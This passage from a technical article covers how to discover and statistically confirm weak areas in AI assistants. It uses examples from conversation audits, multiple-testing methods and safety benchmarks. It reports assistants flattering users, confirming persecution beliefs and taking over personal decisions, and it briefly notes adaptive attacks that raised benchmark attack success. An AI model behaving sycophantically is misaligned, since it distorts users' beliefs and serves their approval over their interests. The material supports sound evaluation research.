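A search that starts from unhappy users can miss failures that people enjoy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a person's beliefs, make value judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave higher-than-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for these harms.

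Clustering revealed more specific patterns within the three kinds of harm, which the researchers had defined beforehand. In one, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that they were being persecuted, with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote every message for users to send in a romantic conversation, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending. Users kept coming back for the next message, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges.

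These are among the most coherent descriptions of alignment failures in real use. The failures would be hard to find with single test prompts, and they are also rare. The most common severe type, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The study mainly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do.

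Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports the clearest measured difference between groups of conversations. The company identified about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and used an automatic grader to check Claude's replies for sycophancy. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

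The sample included about 4,500 conversations about relationships (12% of the total), so sampling error adds only about 1 percentage point either way. They accounted for roughly a third of sycophantic conversations. If the grader is accurate, they form an error slice by the definition used here, and the slice directly concerns alignment. Anthropic found it by sorting the conversations into nine topics chosen in advance, not by clustering.

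Anthropic also examined pushback as a possible cause. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If these rates applied to every topic, relationship conversations would have a sycophancy rate of about 11% (0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%). The actual rate is 25%, so something else must explain most of the difference. One plausible explanation, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude hears only one side of a dispute.

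Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to write new training scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved on other topics too. Because much else changed between the two models, the company doesn't claim that the new scenarios caused the improvement.

### What a search of real conversations leaves out

K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so rare failures, even severe ones, end up among ordinary requests instead of in clusters of their own. Suppose a cluster holds 1,000 health questions, of which three have a concern score of 5 and the rest have a score of 1. The average is 1.012, too close to 1 to stand out. Sorting clusters by their number of 5s would help here, but not if the failure is too rare to appear in the sample. For those failures, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling conversations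 where failures are likely, then correcting the estimated rates.

An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but it was designed to detect only kinds that occur in at least about 3 of every 100,000 responses. That threshold assumes the audit catches every kind that appears ten or more times in the sample.

Privacy protections remove other small groups. Clio normally discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model deletes any cluster whose description contains private information. A weakness that affects speakers of a rare language, or parents of children with a rare disease, could therefore be missed. Anthropic switches off these filters for safety investigations, in which a few authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts, so the filters limit what the public learns more than what the company can find.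 Anthropic also keeps the number of clusters secret, since knowing it could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

Results from one product may not apply to another, because people use them for different things. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on public collections, they found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and many attempts to test models' limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M. On Claude's site, web and mobile development was the largest category. Williams and colleagues predicted misbehaviour in ChatGPT from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reports that the predictions were worst where use has changed most since then, especially for technical work and tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

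A slice's failure rate may carry over to another product better than its share of traffic does. If dosage questions make up 3% of requests to one assistant and 0.3% of requests to another built on the same model, both assistants might fail on 20% of those questions. Those failures would then make up 0.6% of all requests to the first assistant and 0.06% of all requests to the second.

Even within one product, the sample can omit whole kinds of use. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. It would therefore exclude a conversation in which a parent uploaded a photo of a medicine bottle and asked how much to give.

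## Testing whether a discovered slice is real

A group of requests can have a high failure rate purely by luck. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of requests of every kind, so there are no error slices to find. A developer sorts 10,000 requests into 200 clusters of 50. Each cluster will contain one failure on average, but the probability that it contains exactly k is:

P(X = k) = C(50, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

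C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 50. The formula gives a probability of 36.4% for no failures, 37.2% for one, 18.6% for two and 6.1% for three. That leaves about 1.8% for four or more, which is a failure rate of at least 8%. Across 200 clusters, luck alone will therefore produce about 3.6 such clusters on average, and there is a 97% chance of at least one.

A developer who tested one of these clusters on its own would get a p-value of 0.018. This is the probability of seeing at least this many failures if the cluster is no worse than the rest, and it counts as significant by the usual standard of 0.05. A language model could easily write a plausible description of what the four failures share.

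### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. With 200 clusters the limit becomes 0.00025, and a cluster of 50 needs at least seven failures to pass. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses most real slices of this size. A cluster with a true failure rate of 8% would have only a 10% chance of reaching seven failures.

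The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position in the list. That slice and all those before it count as findings. With five slices and p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.40, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four slices pass, while Bonferroni would accept only the first two.

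Both procedures require the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a search that keeps generating candidates. Chung and colleagues avoid this problem in Slice Finder with "alpha-investing", which keeps a running budget for false alarms. Each test uses part of the budget, and each confirmed slice restores some. Their version commits the whole budget to the next test because they assume the largest and clearest slices come first. EvalTree leaves any correction to the user.

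### Why the search data can't confirm a slice

Correcting for the number of tests isn't enough if the search formed the groups to contain failures, as Domino's clustering can. Suppose a cluster of 100 requests has two failures, and the search adds 20 more failures from neighbouring clusters. The cluster's failure rate rises from 2% to 18%, but new requests of the same kind will still fail 2% of the time.

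Double dipping means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured its effect on confidence intervals in simulations. When the data had no real pattern, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value only 37% of the time for differences between clusters, 36% for groups chosen by a decision tree, and under 1% for the highest-scoring of many candidates. When the patterns were strong, the intervals worked almost as intended, so the problem is worst for faint slices, which most need a test.

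The usual remedy is to test the slice on data held out from the search. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) did this with a method that clusters people by how an algorithm treats them. In simulations with no real differences, the clusters looked clearly different on the data that formed them, but the differences disappeared on held-out data. The team then audited the algorithm that Dutch authorities had used to select students for checks on their grants. They formed clusters from 80% of 214,599 records and tested them on the rest. The algorithm had marked 49% of the held-out students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 14% of the others. The clusters used the same three characteristics as the algorithm's fixed rule, so a language model's weaknesses will probably be harder to confirm.

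Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, warn that false positives can remain extremely common even when one dataset defines the clusters and a separate one tests them. This happens when the values being tested also determine which cluster a new item joins. In slice discovery, a developer must therefore assign new requests to a slice using the request alone. A rule that also used the failure label would put new failures in the slice, just as it did with the old ones.

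Some methods avoid splitting the data by calculating a p-value that accounts for the search. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends this approach to clusters found in a neural network's internal representation, but each kind of network and clustering algorithm needs its own derivation. A more general option is to shuffle the failure labels among the requests, rerun the entire search, and repeat this many times. If the worst slice found with shuffled labels often looks as bad as the original slice, the original could easily have arisen by chance.

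A permutation test has to repeat the whole search, including the clustering, on each shuffled copy of the results. *FailureScope* (2026), which groups test questions mainly by which language models fail on them, shuffled the results 1,000 times but kept the original clusters. Because those clusters had been fitted to the unshuffled results, the unshuffled results would tend to score better than the shuffled ones even if the grouping were arbitrary.

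### False discoveries by language models

Language models that search for patterns make many false discoveries. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for conditions under which another model shows a particular behavior, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English or drawing mostly right-handed people. The search methods relied on the searching model's judgement rather than statistical tests. When the team tested each reported pattern on 100 fresh queries, the estimated false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to over 90%. The tasks concern style and image content, so the rates for safety failures could differ, but the methods closely resemble those used in automated red-teaming.

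Adding a test brought the rate down to around the 10% target. Half of the queries went to the search and half to checking what it found. The test uses e-values, which work like winnings from a bet that the pattern is real. The bettor starts with one dollar and, if there is no pattern, can't expect to end up with more than that. Each new batch of evidence multiplies the total, so a developer can keep testing a promising slice without invalidating the result. To hold the false discovery rate to α among K candidates, the procedure reports the k largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which:

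k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (kα)

With 20 candidates and a target of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200, while ten findings need at least 20 each. The guarantee holds even when the candidates overlap, as slices often do.

This reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recover some of the lost discoveries with DISCO, which sets the threshold from the number of candidates it tested instead of a maximum fixed beforehand. The standard version of DISCO keeps the guarantee by giving the model that chooses the next candidate only coarse summaries of earlier results.

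A good test should also be able to reject every proposed difference. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a change. One language model proposes a difference based on 20 pairs of responses, and another uses it to predict which version wrote each unlabeled response to held-out prompts. For a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 differences proposed on prompts about personality and values passed. For a model trained on another model's reasoning, 108 of 135 passed.

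After ten small edits to the facts stored in Llama 3 8B, the summary of the confirmed differences included a greater willingness to justify harm or deception. But Pope and colleagues tested only the individual differences, not the themes that a language model drew from them. The number of differences confirmed on the personality prompts also varied, averaging 41 over three runs with a standard deviation of 12, so one run could give a developer a noticeably different list from the next.

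### What people concluded from discovered slices

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slices lead people to correct beliefs about a model. The team trained an image model to detect everyday objects and studied its real errors instead of planted ones. Domino and PlaneSpot each returned 20 slices, four per object for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, the team made 20 more groups by picking misclassified images at random.

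The 15 participants were students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 slices, without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, participants looked at the top 20 images, described a group on which the model did badly, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. This produced 180 hypotheses, for example that the model misses broccoli on pizza.

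The researchers then looked for images that matched each description and labelled up to 40 per description by hand. They left out hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
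|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

The only statistically significant advantage was Domino's over random errors in correctness. Some individual verdicts are probably wrong because the samples of matching images were small. With 15 images and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 13 percentage points. The overall ranking is more dependable because Domino stayed ahead of PlaneSpot, and PlaneSpot ahead of random errors, at every threshold the team used.

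PlaneSpot's slices were about as coherent as Domino's, and participants found both easier to describe than random errors. But coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. The correlation between the number of images that fit the description and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of hypotheses were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses.

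People also describe the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. So a developer who asks one person or one language model to name a slice gets one of several possible hypotheses.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that a coherent slice can mislead because of how it was selected. Slice discovery methods look for groups with many errors, so they can pick the failures out of a broad group and leave out its successes. Suppose an assistant fails on 20 of 1,000 travel questions, the same 2% rate as everywhere else, and a method returns 25 of these questions, including all 20 failures. Readers will agree that the slice is about travel, and its failure rate is 80%, but the assistant does no worse on travel questions than on others.

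The study used images and one small model, so the exact percentages may not apply to chat assistants. But the same mechanism can arise whenever a method selects for failures and a person then describes their topic.

### Finding every member of a described group

Finding all 1,000 questions would solve the problem in the travel example. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemSlicer, which searches a dataset for everything that fits a given description. It turns the description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?", and can add a few examples answered by a strong model (GPT-4 Turbo in the study). A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every item.

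A keyword search is a poor substitute because it misses many relevant examples. In a set of hotel reviews, only 6% of those about location contained the word "location". The researchers read almost a third of the relevant reviews to write a longer list of words and phrases, but that list still found only 65% of the relevant reviews.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups with known members, in four datasets of hate speech, online comments, hotel reviews and product reviews. The best automatic version had an average F1 score of 71.6%, and a version with a human-edited question reached 75.9%. For 6,000 comments, the automatic version took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.70 per group. The version with human editing cost $9.56, and the team estimated that crowdworkers would have cost $432. These figures are based on 2024 prices and models.

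Accuracy was lowest on the online comments, where the automatic version averaged 56.8%. Errors in the human labels explain part of this. The researchers read 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently included by mistake, and judged that 24 of them did belong in the slice.

Toxicity and sentiment classifiers did significantly worse on seven of the 26 true groups. Despite their imperfect membership, SemSlicer's versions of the groups were good enough to identify all seven, with one false alarm. Wrongly included items usually dilute a difference without removing it, though small differences are easier to miss. Suppose only 60% of the requests that SemSlicer returned for the dosage slice were dosage questions. If the failure rate was 20% on those and 1.4% on the others, the slice's measured failure rate would be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1.4%, or about 12.6%.

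A user who tried SemSlicer first asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The user realised they were really interested in gender-related imbalances of power, and the researchers ran the search again. It is sensible to revise descriptions while exploring, but each new description is a new hypothesis and needs to be tested on its own fresh data.

### A test protocol

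A developer who suspects an error slice can test it in five steps:

1. Fix the description. Write down what belongs in the slice, how to treat borderline cases, what counts as a failure, and how large a gap would matter.
2. Gather fresh members and close non-members. For the dosage slice, non-members might be parents' questions about sleep and adults' questions about their own doses. Choose them from the request alone, before the assistant answers.
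3. Label the responses blind. Mix the two groups together, and don't tell the grader which one is under suspicion. People should check a sample from each, because a grader can be harsher on one kind of response.
4. Compare the failure rates, with an interval for the difference.
5. Repeat the original search with another embedding and another random seed.

The choice of fresh prompts matters because a failure can be specific to one wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave models simple tasks in families of four related prompts, with six attempts at each prompt. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where the model failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on every attempt. These tasks test capability, but a developer who reruns the prompts that first revealed a safety weakness could also mistake one awkward prompt for a weak area.

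In the fourth step, suppose the assistant fails on 48 of 300 fresh dosage questions (16%) and on 9 of 300 close non-members (3%). A 95% interval for the difference is:

0.16 − 0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84/300 + 0.03 × 0.97/300) ≈ 0.13 ± 0.046

The gap is therefore probably between 8 and 18 percentage points. The 16% rate is lower than the 20% in the original data, as one would expect after choosing a slice because it looked bad.

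A comparison of two groups treats each item as either in the slice or out of it. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image models, instead scores how well each item fits the description and checks whether the error rate rises steadily with the score. For the dosage slice, failures should be rarest in questions unrelated to medicines, more common in general questions about them, and most common when a parent asks for an exact dose. A failure rate that rises and falls unevenly across these levels would suggest that the description doesn't capture what the failures have in common.

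The fifth step tests the search more than the slice. If a description passes on fresh data but a second search doesn't find it, the slice is still real, though the search has probably missed others too. Published results on stability vary by method. In *RAILS* (2026), where a language model makes the final decision about which texts belong together, changing the embedding made almost no difference, while changing the language model made a much larger one. A developer using such a method should swap the language model as well.

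Stability alone is weak evidence that a slice is real, because an algorithm can keep dividing a continuous spread of questions in much the same way even if the dividing lines mean nothing. *JE-IRT* (2025) clustered test questions with ten random seeds and got consistent quality scores, but the clusters weren't sharply separated.

### How many prompts the test needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the approximate number of prompts in each is:

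n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value z₁ sets the limit on false alarms and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real difference and is 0.84 for 80%. To tell 2% from 6%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.04² ≈ 7.85 × 47.5 ≈ 373

The developer needs about 373 fresh members and 373 non-members. Testing more slices raises the number, here with a Bonferroni correction:

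| Failure rates to tell apart | Testing one slice | Testing 5 slices | Testing 20 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 20% | 44 | 65 | 83 |
| 2% and 6% | 373 | 555 | 710 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,823 | 5,688 | 7,275 |

These figures are prompts per group for each slice, and the formula is rough for the smallest samples. Testing 20 slices instead of one less than doubles the number of prompts needed for each, whereas detecting a gap of one point instead of four multiplies it by ten. A sensible plan is to search widely, choose a handful of slices with large apparent gaps, and spend the remaining effort on those.

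A test with too few examples can also reject real slices. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), an automated search for better predictive models reported three discoveries from five hypotheses on a small wine dataset. None was significant on held-out data, with p-values between 0.13 and 1. On a larger dataset, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the same strict test found all three real effects and rejected both false ones. A non-significant result on 50 prompts is therefore weak evidence that a slice is harmless.

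Repeated responses to the same prompt don't count as separate prompts. If the correlation between the outcomes of two responses to the same prompt is r, then m responses to each of n prompts are equivalent to about nm / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent responses. With 75 prompts, five responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the developer has 375 responses but the equivalent of only 125 independent ones. Responses can vary even at temperature zero, where Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text across five random seeds for only 73.4% of prompts.

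### Rare and severe failures

Some of the most important failures are too rare to test with any practical sample. By the formula above, telling a slice's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from a comparison rate of 1 in 100,000 takes more than 100,000 prompts in each group. The sample from the slice would then contain only about 11 real failures. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 1,000 would add about 107 false alarms, so people would have to read every flagged response.

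A slice can also have a nonzero failure rate even when testing finds no failures. If a developer tests n independent prompts and sees no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure.

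*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a test set to a much larger number of queries. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, then uses the pattern among the riskiest queries to forecast the highest probability that the larger number will reach. This can warn of a failure that never appeared in the test, but it assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment, so the forecast will miss any kind of request that the test omits.

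A developer shouldn't wait for a statistically significant difference between groups before fixing a severe failure. One confirmed response that gives instructions for a dangerous overdose is enough to justify a fix. Repeating the prompt and trying close variations will show how easily the failure recurs, and the developer can check afterwards whether it belongs to a wider slice. Pope and colleagues warn that their method examines typical responses and may miss rare or adversarial failures.

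### Predicting failure and causing it

The dosage slice can pass every test above even if the assistant fails more often on dosage questions only because they tend to be long. Suppose the assistant fails on 24% of long requests and 4% of short ones, whatever the subject. If 80% of dosage questions are long, it will fail on 20% of them (0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4%). If only 10% of the close non-members are long, it will fail on 6% of those. The slice will predict failure on fresh data, although asking about a dose has no effect.

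For some purposes, a slice only needs to predict failures. A developer could send all dosage questions to a stricter safety classifier, which would catch many failures as long as parents kept writing long messages. But training the assistant on more dosage questions might do little for long requests about other topics.

To find the cause, the developer needs an experiment like the earlier one with hyperlinks, such as writing 200 dosage questions in both a long and a short form:

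| | Short form fails | Short form succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Long form fails | 4 | 44 |
| Long form succeeds | 4 | 148 |

The 152 pairs with the same outcome in both forms give no evidence about whether length matters. In 44 of the other 48 pairs, only the long form failed, and in the remaining four, only the short form failed. If length made no difference, these 48 should split about evenly. A second set of pairs could keep the length fixed and replace the dosage question with one about sleep.

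Rewriting a message can change more than the developer intended. For example, a shorter version might leave out the child's weight, which might give the assistant less to get wrong. Developers can reduce this risk by having several people or models write the pairs and by checking that both versions contain the same request.

When a slice's description combines several properties, each property needs its own experiment. Pope and colleagues note that their confirmed differences often combine tone, style and content, because any of these can help tell two models apart. A slice described as "long messages from worried parents about doses" could pass a test on fresh data because of the messages' length, the parents' worry, the subject or some combination of these.

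## Comparing discovered slices with hand-built taxonomies

A developer could list the likely weak areas in advance instead of searching for them. To build such a taxonomy by hand, people decide which harms or behaviours matter, define each one and write test prompts for it. Most published safety tests work this way, so slice discovery is worth doing only if it finds weaknesses that hand-built taxonomies miss.

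### How people choose the categories

AIR-Bench 2024 takes its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, which it breaks down into 314 specific risks. It arranges these in four levels, with four broad groups at the top. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, and GPT-4o grades the responses with separate instructions for each category. These grades agree well with human ones (a kappa of 0.86).

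Because each category comes from a written rule, a company can look up which tests relate to its obligations. Automated decision-making, for example, concerns regulators in the EU, the US and China. Some prompts in that category describe a person and ask whether that person qualifies financially for something. Most of the 22 models in the first round of tests gave a decision without warning against using it in real life.

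*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons whose 12 hazard categories were agreed by consensus in a working group. The group was open to anyone but made up mainly of researchers and engineers. Five of the hazards are physical, such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and five are nonphysical, such as privacy and defamation. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, so a developer can leave them out where they don't apply.

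For each hazard, the group wrote down what makes a response acceptable or unacceptable. Three suppliers then wrote 24,000 prompts, 2,000 for each hazard. Half are for practice and half are secret, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. Several language models grade the responses together, and the share of violating responses determines the grade:

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
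|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

The reference rate is the worse of the scores of the two safest small open models, so it should fall as such models improve. A system that violates the standard in 2.4% of its responses is graded "good" when the reference rate is 2%, but would be graded "fair" if the rate fell to 1%. Percentages are therefore better than grades for comparing models over several years.

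### How refusal rates differ between categories

A fixed set of prompts lets people compare models released years apart. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published AIR-Bench scores for eight models from that year, all since superseded. A score of 1 means the model refused every harmful prompt.

| Model | Average | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
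|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

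GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have similar averages but different weak points. Seven of the eight models did worst on system and operational risks, while GPT-5 did best there and worst on content safety. These scores don't measure needless refusal.

Narrower categories also differ. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, took four AIR-Bench refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and combined them with how common each kind of content is in WildChat. Their formula is:

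calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 | Requests not refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 6.9 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. The published table gives different results for sexual content and violence, which don't match its own inputs. By these figures, the model refused violent requests less often than sexual ones, but in actual use it would let through about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones. The estimate assumes that people's real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, which may be more blatant. It also doesn't account for severity.

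At the finest level of a taxonomy, measured refusal rates become unreliable. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts for each of its 314 specific risks. If a model's true refusal rate for a risk is 80%, a rate measured from 18 prompts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 314 categories, some will look weak by chance, just as some discovered clusters do.

Other benchmarks have the opposite problem, because models' scores on them barely differ. HELM Safety averages scores on five safety benchmarks, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on it. The report suggests that such benchmarks may no longer be fine-grained enough to separate the leading models.

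### A weakness inside a category

The dosage questions show how a taxonomy can include a topic and still miss a failure. AILuminate puts health advice under its "specialised advice" hazard. Under the written standard, an answer is acceptable if it includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and graders don't check whether the advice is accurate. An assistant that told a parent to give twice the safe dose, then recommended seeing a doctor, would normally pass. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark leaves out.

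Suppose the standard did count wrong doses, and 20 of the 1,000 secret prompts on specialised advice concerned medicines for children. If the assistant failed on 20% of those and 2% of the rest, its rate for the hazard would be:

(20 × 0.20 + 980 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 2.36%

With a reference rate of 2%, the grade would be "good", the same as if the weakness didn't exist. A search within the category might find the 20 prompts, but only four of them would be failures, so the developer would need to write more prompts before drawing any conclusion.

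Most taxonomies also sort prompts by subject, so they can miss failures that depend on a request's wording unless someone adds categories for them. One study for AILuminate adapted its prompts to each system under test. In a preliminary analysis, their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, and techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on others.

### Clustering the benchmarks themselves

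Researchers have also clustered test prompts to check what the categories cover. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh and colleagues used k-means to group the benchmark's own prompts into 13 clusters, which GPT-4 then named. GPT-4 used "violent crimes" and "intellectual property" twice each, which leaves at most 11 different names. If all the names came from the list of 12 hazards, at least one hazard had no cluster of its own, even though every hazard had the same number of prompts.

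Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared AILuminate with four other sets of safety prompts in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*. They embedded the prompts, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and grouped them into six clusters. The sets covered the clusters unevenly. GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. A developer who used only one set would test some harms heavily and others hardly at all.

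The clusters were moderately distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.47 out of 1. But the team measured this after compressing the embeddings, which can distort distances, and after choosing settings that gave high scores. GretelAI and WildGuardMix might also have stood out partly because of the length and style of their prompts. The typical prompt in each has over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three sets.

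The method was also unlikely to name a new kind of harm, because GPT-4 chose each cluster's name from an existing taxonomy, Aegis 2.0, and never used the option "other". No model answered the prompts in this study, so it shows gaps in what the benchmarks test but not the slices where models make errors.

A different approach is to ask which prompts separate one model from another. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this for the UK AI Security Institute with eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Item response theory comes from the design of school and psychological tests. In a common form, the probability that a model passes an item is:

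P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's level of some underlying trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from models below it. If θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The program estimates all three from the table of passes and failures and can use several traits at once.

Three traits explained most of the differences between models across the eight benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score, which is 97% to 99% fewer items than in the full benchmark. Much of the benchmarks' content is therefore redundant for comparing models.

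Test items that seem redundant for comparing models can still help find where one model fails. Two models could have the same level on all three traits while only one of them gave dangerous answers about children's medicines. Those few prompts would barely change the trait estimates, and a ten-item test would probably include none of them. An item that every model fails doesn't help distinguish between models, but it may reveal the most widespread weakness.

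### Recovering categories that people already know

One way to evaluate discovery methods is to hide a set of hand-made categories and see which ones the methods recover. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) did this with two capability tests, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) and MathCAMPS (4,900 school maths problems, each linked to one of 49 curriculum standards).

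The team measured each category's coverage and error ratio. Coverage is the share of all the model's failures that fall in the category. The error ratio is the number of failures in the category divided by the number of successes. A category counted as a known weakness if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model failed at least a third of the time. The dosage questions have 30% coverage and an error ratio of 60 / 240, or 0.25, so they would not have qualified. Stringham and colleagues accept that a lower limit makes sense in fields such as medicine.

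Four methods then tried to describe the weaknesses:

- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the failures and asks what they have in common.
- D5 compares the failures with the successes.
- IntegrAI clusters embeddings into regions, has a language model describe each one, and corrects the description with similar examples from outside the region.
- Mapper Graphs divides the embeddings into overlapping clusters and links those that share members. It merges linked clusters when that raises the product of coverage and error ratio, then has GPT-4o describe the best ones.

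Suppose there are 200 failures in total, and two linked clusters with negligible overlap. For each cluster, the share of all failures it contains is multiplied by its ratio of failures to successes. The first has 30 failures and 60 successes, which gives 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The second has 20 failures and 80 successes, which gives 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Together they have 50 failures and 140 successes, which gives about 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, so Mapper Graphs would merge them.

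To score a method, OpenAI's o3-mini rated how well each description matched each known weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method's recall is:

R = (1/|T|) Σ_t max_g s(t, g)

T is the set of known weaknesses, and s(t, g) is the rating for weakness t and description g. Each weakness gets the rating of its best-matching description. The team checked the ratings for direct prompting and found them close to a person's. The table gives the number of known weaknesses in brackets.

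| Model and test | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
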